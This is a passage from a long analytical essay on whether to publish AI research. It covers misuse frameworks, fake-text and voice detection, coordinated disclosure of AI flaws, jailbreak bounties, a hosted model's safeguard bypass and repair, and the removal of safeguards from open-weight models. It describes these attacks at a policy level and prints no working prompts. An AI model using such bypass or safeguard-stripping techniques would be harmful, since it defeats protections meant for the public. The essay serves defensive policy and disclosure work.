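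Advocates of release could say that the full GPT-2 had been public for months without visible harm, and OpenAI could answer that it had released the model only after checking. But the forums are a poor source on skilled groups, who do not discuss their work in public, and the lack of misuse does not show whether defenders had gained from having the weights.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe published their framework in 2020, partly in response to this dispute. They thought AI researchers had borrowed both the vocabulary of computer security and its conclusion that disclosure usually helps defenders. That conclusion depends on facts about software, and their framework separates those facts so that readers can check whether each one holds in another field. The framework covers intentional misuse and compares what attackers and defenders can do if a researcher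 publishes with what they could do otherwise.

The comparison begins with what they call counterfactual possession, meaning that someone would have had the knowledge anyway. An attacker might discover it himself or get it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe insist on looking at all potential attackers, because an argument about the ablest of them, such as state agencies with their own researchers, says little about the rest. (They exclude the likelihood that another research group will publish, for reasons that matter more when one asks how long withholding a model delays anyone.)

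Publishing a defensive insight helps defenders less if they would have reached it anyway. Large companies such as Facebook may well do so, since they employ many AI researchers. Publication can also warn defenders of a danger, but the warning is useful only if they have not already thought of it. News of a software flaw is valuable because a program may contain thousands of hidden ones, but a model that writes convincing text has an obvious misuse, so its victims may learn little from a warning.

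Another factor is the capacity to absorb and apply published research. Some attackers do not read research or could not follow it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others leave months of work to do. Knowledge useful for defense may also help attackers, and vice versa. For example, a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a detector for fake text. Plans for a uranium centrifuge are much less useful to defenders, since studying them does not help anyone build a better bunker.

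The remaining factors concern only the defence. One is how many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem. Another is whether a good solution exists, which depends on whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether detecting it is enough to stop it. The last is how hard it is to spread a solution. The owner of a website can fix it for all its users at once, but getting a population to change its locks or habits means persuading people one by one.

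Shevlane and Dafoe do not assign numbers to these factors or say how to combine them. They do say that the possible damage multiplies the result, so a disclosure that slightly favours attackers is worse if it concerns Facebook than if it concerns a small website.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

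A calculation with invented figures shows how the zone moves. Suppose 1,110 people want to attack a widely used system, and a researcher is deciding whether to publish a written description of its weakness or a finished tool that exploits it.

| Would-be attackers | Number | Able to attack anyway | Able with a description | Able with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 80% |
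| Competent criminals | 100 | 5% | 60% | 100% |
| Specialists | 10 | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Without publication, about 12 of the would-be attackers can attack. The description adds 68, of whom 55 are competent criminals, the group in the Goldilocks zone. Most specialists would have managed without the description, and most amateurs cannot use it. The tool adds 898, nearly all of them amateurs. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the security term for people who run attack programs they don't understand.

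They also describe the opposite extreme, the "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Here even specialists could not have attacked without the publication, so the zone includes them too. An AI research paper released with its code and weights may extend the zone in both directions.

Even if determined attackers would get the knowledge anyway, publishing a tool can create many more attackers. In the invented figures, seven of the ten specialists would have got the knowledge without the tool, yet the tool multiplies the number of attackers by about 75. Counting attackers can exaggerate the danger, though, because one specialist may do more harm than hundreds of amateurs.

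### A bug, a lock and a voice

Shevlane and Dafoe apply their factors to several fields, and three of their cases differ in instructive ways.

| | Software bug | Master-key flaw | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often | Some would | Skilled groups would |
| What else do they need? | A working exploit | A key to one door and some blanks | Recordings of the voice and a convincing story |
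| Who looks for a solution? | The vendor | Lock makers and building owners | Banks, telephone companies and researchers |
| Is there a full solution? | Yes, a patch | Only giving up master keys | None that keeps voices useful as proof |
| What does spreading it cost? | Little, if updates are automatic | New locks, door by door | New habits, person by person |

Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers are fairly likely to find a given software bug on their own, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. But 2017 estimates of the rediscovery rate range from about 6 to 20 per cent a year, so this is less certain than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest. The argument that publishing helps defenders is stronger, because a patch removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute.

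In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the locks used in offices, hotels and apartment blocks where one master key opens every door. Each lock accepts both the tenant's key and the master. A tenant can therefore work out the master key one notch at a time by testing altered copies of her own key on her own door. If keys have six notches, each with ten possible depths, there are a million combinations, but she needs at most 54 tests.

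As with the software bug, the method of attack is simple, and some locksmiths appear to have known of it already. But defending against it is quite different, because Blaze wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed apart from replacing the system with one that has no master key. Owners would lose the convenience of a master key, and somebody would have to visit every door.

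Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, and Shevlane and Dafoe see the dispute as a clash between the habits of two professions. Computer specialists often say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves, but a tenant who learned of the flaw could not change the building's locks. Publication still helped owners with a few valuable rooms, who could take those rooms off the master system. Given these factors, though, I doubt the warning protected as many buildings as the method exposed, and nobody seems to have counted.

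In 2019 thieves imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone and persuaded a manager at one of the company's subsidiaries to transfer about €220,000. The company's insurer believed that they had used speech-generating software. The thieves exploited the ordinary practice of recognising people by their voices, which is useful, which nobody designed and which no vendor can withdraw. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this to be typical of AI misuse, because AI automates things that only people could do before, so it can take a person's place wherever others rely on dealing with a human.

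Publishing a voice-cloning model gives fraudsters a tool they can use immediately, while defenders get mainly a warning and some material for building detectors. The case for publication therefore depends heavily on how well detection works.

### How far detection helps

Zellers defended releasing Grover by arguing that a model good at generating fake news is also good at detecting it. Shevlane and Dafoe raise two problems. First, an attacker can use the detector too, and discard whatever it flags. The Grover team tried this and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Second, a detector may work but be impractical. Screening telephone calls for cloned voices would mean monitoring private conversations, using a lot of computing power and disturbing honest callers.

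Even an accurate detector could raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text was right about 95 per cent of the time on a test in which half the samples were machine-written. Suppose a bank had a voice detector that caught 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine callers. If ten of the bank's 100,000 daily calls were fake, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 genuine callers. OpenAI did not think its detector was accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and with evidence such as how many accounts share an internet address.

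OpenAI's experiments also cast doubt on whether defenders need a generator's weights. Its best detector was RoBERTa, which OpenAI trained on samples of GPT-2's output. RoBERTa is a different kind of model from GPT-2 and cannot write fluent text. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this result partly contradicted the Grover team. A developer could therefore publish samples and withhold the weights, as OpenAI had done in May 2019 when it released 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2.

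The weights do help defenders against an attacker who alters the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76 per cent. A defender with the weights could make her own altered versions and train a detector on them. Without the weights, she would have to wait for the forgeries to appear. Release therefore gives defenders some benefit, but attackers can use the same retraining to evade detection.

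### The tentative conclusion and its critics

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They do not say how large the fraction is, and they accept that technical or social remedies will counter many kinds of misuse. They claim more firmly that AI researchers cannot assume that publication favours defenders.

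This conclusion depends on the claim that social weaknesses are hard to fix, but some are not. The manager in the voice fraud could have hung up and called his superior back on a known number. A company can adopt that rule in a day, and it also works against human impersonators. This suggests that the weakness lay more in one company's payment procedure than in the human habit of trusting voices. Publishing a voice-cloning model, or even just demonstrating one, might frighten companies into adopting such rules. The practice spreads much more slowly among families, because nobody can require every grandparent to call back when someone who sounds like a grandchild phones for help.

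Gokaslan and Cohen's replication is harder to reconcile with the framework. If two students can rebuild a model for $50,000, many attackers could get it anyway, and publication adds less harm than Shevlane and Dafoe fear. But the students also had access to expert advice and free computing from Google. Spammers looking for cheap text in 2019 had neither, and OpenAI's monitoring of forums suggests that few were interested in getting them. Replication by researchers shows that the most capable attackers are hard to stop, but it is weaker evidence about people in the Goldilocks zone.

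Any disclosure that alerts defenders also risks alerting attackers, even if it contains nothing attackers can use. OpenAI showed that a developer can warn the public about synthetic text without releasing the full model, but press coverage of the warning seems to have prompted the discussion of misuse on the forums.

Shevlane and Dafoe drew their main examples from impersonation and fake text. Their point about social weaknesses does not apply directly to AI that attacks computers, where an ordinary patch may fix the weakness. This difference is a reason to judge each kind of capability separately, as they also say.

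### Synthetic text and voices after 2020

Later experience has supported their doubts about detection. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector for text from many different models. It recognised only 26 per cent of machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the same year Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as machine-written.

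Schools were affected most. In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had listed fraudulent essays among the likely misuses. The weakness was that schools accepted homework as proof that a pupil can write. Teachers can go back to supervised examinations, but that takes time and each school has to arrange it for itself, which is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe predicted.

Evidence on disinformation is more reassuring. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. Producing text may never have been the main obstacle for propagandists, who also need people to read it. However, OpenAI could observe only its own customers, so it would not have seen a campaign that ran a downloaded model.

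Voice cloning became a practical tool for fraud and deception. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on automated calls, which generally requires the recipient's consent, covered AI-generated voices. The ruling is about as centralized as a social remedy can be, but it deters only callers who expect to be traced. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred some $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

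These cases show that the weakness was real, but they are poor evidence about the effects of publication. The New Hampshire recording apparently came from a hosted service, whose provider suspended the customer. Solaiman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that easy-to-use interfaces could matter more to unskilled people than the models themselves, as happened with an app for swapping faces in videos. A hosted product can therefore extend the Goldilocks zone to amateurs even if nobody publishes the weights, though the provider can still close their accounts.

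In March 2024 OpenAI again described a model without releasing it. Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and the company advised banks to stop using voices to identify customers. The advice came close to naming a group of people who could do something specific about the danger, which EFF had found missing in 2019. Banks could follow it without having the model.

### Benefits outside security

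Shevlane and Dafoe count only the effect of publication on misuse. They leave out economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation among researchers and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. They warn that their framework should be only one input to a decision to publish. A release that slightly increases fraud may still be worthwhile if its other benefits are large enough.

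Publishing GPT-2 also had benefits. By the end of 2019 people had used it to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run a text adventure game. Gokaslan and Cohen's replication remained useful after the security argument for it was no longer current. To train their model, they had to rebuild the collection of web pages that OpenAI had kept private, and they published their version as OpenWebText. In April 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

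The popularity of OpenWebText is a good argument for openness, but it does not show whether openness makes anyone safer. Advocates who rely on such benefits have to weigh them against a possible loss of security. They also have to consider who benefits and who is harmed, since the researchers who use an open model are seldom the people deceived by cloned voices.

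## Reporting flaws in AI systems

In 2019 EFF objected that OpenAI had nobody to warn about GPT-2, since no vendor could protect the public from convincing fake text. AI is most like ordinary software when the flaw is in the model itself, such as a tendency to invent medical advice or a safeguard that is easy to bypass, because there is a vendor to report it to. If the model is hosted, the provider can sometimes correct the flaw for every user on the same day, as when OpenAI restored an earlier version of the over-flattering GPT-4o.

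### What a report contains and who receives it

An organisation that wants to hear about vulnerabilities has to give people a way to report them. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that the report reaches someone who can help fix the problem. A useful report on software names the product and version, lists the steps that reproduce the fault and describes its effect.

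Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting flaws, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. Developers told them that a name like "Claude" covers many models, versions and settings, which people reach through a website, an API or another company's product. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know which of these the reporter was using, and in which country, because laws differ. Most of the forms collect only the model's name. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form of MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53. Longer forms can collect more of the facts the recipient needs, but they discourage people from reporting.

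The obvious place to report a flaw in an AI system is its provider, but the person who found it can also go to a coordinating centre such as CERT/CC, or to a database that collects cases of harm. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know of these channels, or could not tell which one applied to their finding.

There is no settled waiting period between privately reporting an AI flaw and publishing it, but some researchers have borrowed one from software. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a group that found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. Recipients need to know whether a reporter has already published or is about to, but Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT and Google ask for this on their forms.

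### Flaws judged against a model's stated purpose

Cattell and colleagues wanted to adapt coordinated disclosure to faults that are not vulnerabilities. CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that marks down women may harm none of these. The researchers therefore defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design.

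This definition works only if someone has written down the intent and scope. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors do this in an extended model card, a public document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. For example, the card of a program that detects malicious files might state that it misses one in ten. A single missed file would then not count as a flaw, but evidence that the program misses a quarter of them would. The card would also list known problems that the vendor cannot fix within a year, and reports about those would not count.

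A vendor could avoid criticism by writing a vague model card with a long list of exclusions. Cattell and colleagues propose that an unplanned use should come within scope once enough people have adopted it. Longpre and colleagues go further and count as a flaw any behaviour that breaks even an implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Their definition is harder for a vendor to evade, but it leaves more room for argument about what the policy was.

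Under the 2024 proposal, the reporter submits sample prompts and the model's responses. The vendor may reject the report because the samples do not support it, the behaviour is within the stated intent, or the reporter chose the samples unfairly. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data. In software, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects can publish it, and readers can test the flaw themselves. With a hosted model, only the provider can tell whether fifty bad answers are typical of the millions the model gives. That is a good reason for a panel, although it would have authority only over vendors that agreed to take part.

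### One company, two faults

Suppose that the company selling appointment-booking software to three hundred clinics receives two reports in the same week.

A patient reports in two sentences that a clinic's booking software showed her a stranger's booking. A programmer follows her steps, sees the same page, adds the missing check and confirms that the page is now blocked. If the company runs the software for all the clinics, the patient can check the repair with one attempt and publish her report the next day without endangering anybody.

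The other report concerns a hosted model, supplied by another firm, that reads patients' messages and marks each one urgent or routine. A volunteer at an advice centre for migrants suspects that it underrates the urgency of messages in hesitant English. One wrongly marked message would prove little, because the model makes mistakes with everyone's messages. With the company's permission, she writes 500 messages describing urgent symptoms, each in a fluent and a hesitant version, and counts how many of each version the model marks as routine.

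The company responds the same day by adding an instruction to disregard the quality of the English, and rewords it until the volunteer's messages come out well. It also forwards her report to the model's provider. The invented results are as follows:

| Test | Fluent, wrongly marked routine | Hesitant, wrongly marked routine |
|---|---|---|
| Her 500 messages, before the change | 2% | 11% |
| Her 500 messages, after the change | 2% | 1% |
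| 500 new messages, after the change | 2% | 4% |
| The same new messages, on the provider's next model | 1% | 7% |

The company cannot correct a faulty line of code, because the fault is a tendency spread through the model's weights. The repair also works better on the messages that prompted it than on new ones. If the clinics receive 6,000 urgent messages a month in hesitant English, the model misplaces about 660 of them before the change and 240 after it. This is a large improvement, but a software fix that left a third of the booking records exposed would not be considered a patch.

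Cattell and colleagues recommend that vendors keep the samples from every accepted report and retest them periodically, since a fault may return in a later version. They also suggest adding the samples to the training data, which conflicts with using them as a test. A model trained on the samples may handle them well but still fail on similar ones, so the vendor should keep some out of the training data.

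Nobody is attacking the clinics through this second fault. Publishing the volunteer's full results would not help criminals, so the usual reason for delay doesn't apply, and clinics could begin checking routine messages by hand. The company could reasonably ask for a week or two to check her samples, because a report of bias may rest on a biased selection, as Cattell and colleagues warn, but a 90-day wait would mostly prolong the harm.

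### Fixes that lower a failure rate

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that patches for flaws in machine learning often fix them only partly, and are very expensive or considerably reduce performance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that safeguards had improved, but its testers could still bypass them in every system they tried, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

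How much a partial fix is worth depends on whether somebody is trying to cause the failure. In the clinics, cutting the error rate by two-thirds cuts the harm by about two-thirds. An attacker can keep trying. If a trick gets past a safeguard with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about seven attempts. If a fix lowers the chance per attempt to one in a thousand, he needs about 700. He can still get through, but the provider of a hosted model has about 700 opportunities to notice him and close his account. The fix therefore protects best when the provider also monitors for attacks.

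Many vendors refuse reports of some flaws because they are hard to fix. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. Eight of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, excluded them. Six of the seven that mentioned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, excluded those. Vendors said that the behaviour was expected, that they could not reproduce it, or that it had no measurable effect on security. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible".

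These explanations make sense for a programme that pays for bugs programmers can remove. They are weaker if the purpose is to learn how often safeguards fail. In its remark about the user's own session, Google also overlooks users who want help harming someone else.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Vendors focused on technical vulnerabilities, while most recorded incidents concerned harmful content.

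### Flaws that several providers share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Conventional software also has shared flaws, such as Heartbleed, but the OpenSSL project could write one patch for everyone to install. Each AI provider has to fix its own model, and may not know that it needs to. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A researcher who wants to warn several companies usually has to fill in a different form for each.

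A researcher who reports the same flaw to several companies may get a different reaction from each, or none at all. According to Piao and colleagues, Nicholas Boucher and his co-authors found the same weakness in several companies' language systems but received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, think that adapting existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail". A CVE entry typically describes a fault in a particular product, but many attacks on AI would work on almost any model of the same general kind. It is often unclear who owns such a fault, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce it because companies keep their models and data confidential. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to oversee reporting and guide the organisations involved.

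Longpre and many of the same co-authors had been more hopeful in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre might pass on reports by labelling each one. Meta could subscribe to reports labelled with the name of one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports that affect cybersecurity.

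FLARE-AI is a web form for reporting flaws in AI systems, which Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to thirty fields, six of them required. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it produces one report that they can send to any of several dozen developers, coordinators and databases. By default the form keeps no copy, since a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

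### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a safeguard usually requires breaking the provider's terms, and an automatic filter cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage independent work by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. Researchers who lose their accounts can no longer study a hosted model.

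Security researchers have somewhat better protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the main American anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The volunteer with her 500 messages is not obviously doing security research, because she is looking for unfairness rather than a way to break into the system.

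A company can partly fill this gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. In the data of Piao and colleagues, 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI contained one, compared with 18 per cent of the others. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard version for AI research. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover safety work and unintended behaviour as well as security. Companies may choose whether to adopt it, and one company's promise does not bind other companies or prosecutors, so a researcher who tests models from several companies needs a promise from each.

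### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Piao and colleagues found in 2025 that 36 per cent of the vendors they studied had no reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies. Companies that make models did much better than those that sell data analysis tools.

The leading laboratories now pay for some reports about safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the request, and is also meant to be the only legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. OpenAI has long paid for reports of ordinary vulnerabilities, and Infosecurity Magazine counts 409 rewards between April 2023 and March 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme for safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. This is closer to what Cattell and colleagues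 proposed, but OpenAI says the aim is to prevent misuse or abuse that could cause tangible harm, so a report on hesitant English probably would not qualify.

In September 2025, Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting the disclosure of software flaws to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports can take considerable resources and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass, how to handle one that works on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be.

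Legislators have paid more attention to incidents than to flaws. Longpre and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported. That duty begins once something has gone wrong, whereas the volunteer could have warned the clinics before any patient was harmed.

### When to withhold the details

A report that a safeguard has failed usually includes the model's name, how often the safeguard failed, what the model helped with, and the exact prompt. Customers, regulators and other providers can use nearly all of this, but an attacker mainly wants the prompt and perhaps the harmful answer. A researcher can therefore publish the failure and its rate while sharing the prompt only with people who need it to fix the flaw.

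Schneier's objection to vague warnings applies here, because a vendor can dismiss a reported failure that nobody else can check. But an independent institute, or a panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose, could repeat the test privately and say publicly whether the report was true.

How long a researcher withholds a jailbreak's wording should depend on the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. There is little reason to hide a prompt that only makes a model swear. If a prompt gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it after a fixed deadline, as is done with software flaws, is unsafe because the provider's fix may be partial and a small variation may still work. I think a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may reasonably keep its wording private permanently, provided that she sets a date for announcing that the failure occurred.

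Deciding when to publish is harder when a flaw affects several providers. Publishing as soon as one has responded exposes the others' users, while waiting for all of them lets the slowest provider determine the date. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. This favours telling only a few companies about the most dangerous flaws and sharing the rest widely.

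In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Keeping such techniques from the public is sensible, but a private programme also lets the company decide whether to disclose how many participants succeeded. It could publish that number without helping attackers.

Keeping the wording of a jailbreak secret stops being useful once it is circulating on forums, because attackers have it and only some defenders do. If the same wording works on a model that people have downloaded, even a long delay before publication may protect nobody, because the developer cannot change the downloaded copies.

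## Fixing and recalling a model after its weights are released

Premise 3 of the argument for release is that faults people find get fixed, and the fixes reach those exposed. The premise comes from software, where somebody finds the fault, a programmer writes a fix, the vendor ships it, and the owners of the affected computers install it. A hosted model can go through these steps faster than most software. With a downloaded model, anyone can find a fault and the developer may be able to fix it, but nobody can make sure the corrected version replaces the old one.

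### Repairing a hosted model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass these safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed restrictions on 12 June that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all its users.

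Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company fixed the model by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When a request is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and from then on every user's requests passed through the new classifier without anyone having to install it.

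Anthropic was judging its own repair, though it reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, on top of the many that Anthropic was already blocking as a deliberate safety margin. A good software patch usually avoids this drawback. When the booking company adds its missing check, for example, honest patients notice nothing.

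Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, an issue Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute had left open in 2025. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A provider could then use the rating to decide which reports need a fix within hours.

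### Repairing a downloaded model

Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's rollback of the overly flattering GPT-4o update with its release of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone found a serious fault in the gpt-oss model, OpenAI could replace the published version with a corrected one, but the copies already downloaded would still work.

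Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Developers often forbid harmful uses in the licence but have little means of enforcing it. Meta's licence, for example, prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered versions of open models.

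The three repairs compare as follows:

| Step | Booking software that each clinic runs itself | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Users and anyone who inspects the program | Users, invited testers and the provider's own monitoring | Anyone who has the weights |
| Fix | A programmer changes a few lines | The provider adds a filter, retrains the model or restores an earlier version | The developer, or anyone else, retrains the model |
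| Ship | The vendor sends out an update | The provider changes its own servers | The developer publishes a new version |
| Install | Each clinic | Nobody needs to | Each holder who wants to |
| Remaining danger | Clinics that have not updated | Ways round the repair that nobody has reported | Every old copy and every altered copy |

Open weights do well in the first row because outsiders can examine the model closely, and fairly well in the second because outsiders can try out fixes without the developer's permission. Open weights have difficulty in the fourth row.

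### Who has to install the repair

The clinics want the booking company's patch because the flaw exposes their own patients. Some faults in downloaded models similarly give users their own reason to want a fix. Suppose the booking company has downloaded the model that underrates messages in hesitant English, rather than using a hosted one. If the developer publishes a better version, the company has good reason to switch, though it may be slow because it has to repeat its tests and any training of its own. Casper and colleagues also point out that open-weight models often pass through several organisations that modify and redistribute them, so a correction may have to reach users through the same organisations. Still, Premise 3 holds here about as well as it does for software.

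Now suppose the fault is that the model will help people break into booking systems, and the developer publishes a new version that refuses. The clinics would like everyone to switch, but a criminal has the copy that endangers them. He would rather keep the old version, because the new safeguard restricts him, whereas a software patch protects the person who installs it.

High uptake of a new version is therefore much less reassuring for models than for software. If 9,990 of the 10,000 organisations that hold the old version replace it, the developer has done better than almost any software vendor. But if the three that want to attack clinics are among the ten that kept it, the new version does nothing to stop them. People already alter open-weight models for harmful use, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic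 child sexual abuse material.

Advocates of release can reply that software patches often go uninstalled too. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in the way Windows shares files. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, struck through that flaw on 12 May and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Some of the machines at risk ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely updated.

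WannaCry is a fair objection to the assumption that finding a flaw leads smoothly to safety, and Premise 3 is weaker for software than its advocates usually suggest. However, a hospital that had installed the patch was safe from this worm whatever its neighbours did, and one that had not could install it the next day. A clinic threatened by an old copy of a model cannot fix that copy, so it can protect itself only by repairing something else.

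### Repairing the model before release

If a developer cannot correct its models after release, it can try to make them safe beforehand. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, ten of which concern choosing the training data, training the model to resist harmful alteration, and testing altered versions.

Training models to resist alteration has mostly worked poorly. Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it withstands hostile retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other people test such defences, the best last only around several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

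One likely reason is that training a model to refuse, or to suppress a topic, leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Another approach is to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed.

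The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two of them, a classifier judged whether its content was actually unwanted. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8 per cent of the main collection.

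O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can score well on this kind of test without knowing the facts. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent, while guessing among four options should give 25. They therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. In that harder form, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

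In the more important experiment, O'Brien and colleagues imitated someone who downloads a filtered model and tries to put the knowledge back, by retraining the models on specialist biology text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods. They also did not regain the knowledge after retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Honest companies routinely retrain models, so a safeguard that ordinary retraining removes is of little use.

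### How far filtering can go

The experiment tested filtering only on small models, so it does not establish that filtering solves the problem. The models had 6.9 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to compete even with others of their own size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, which Casper and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. Earlier filtering also did little for gpt-oss.

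The retraining was also modest for a determined attacker, at about 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that running it for longer would cost little more. They suggest that good training material may be the real obstacle, since the questions and texts they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues are less sure that this would stop anyone for long. If it does stop people, they will mostly be amateurs and small groups, many of whom are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

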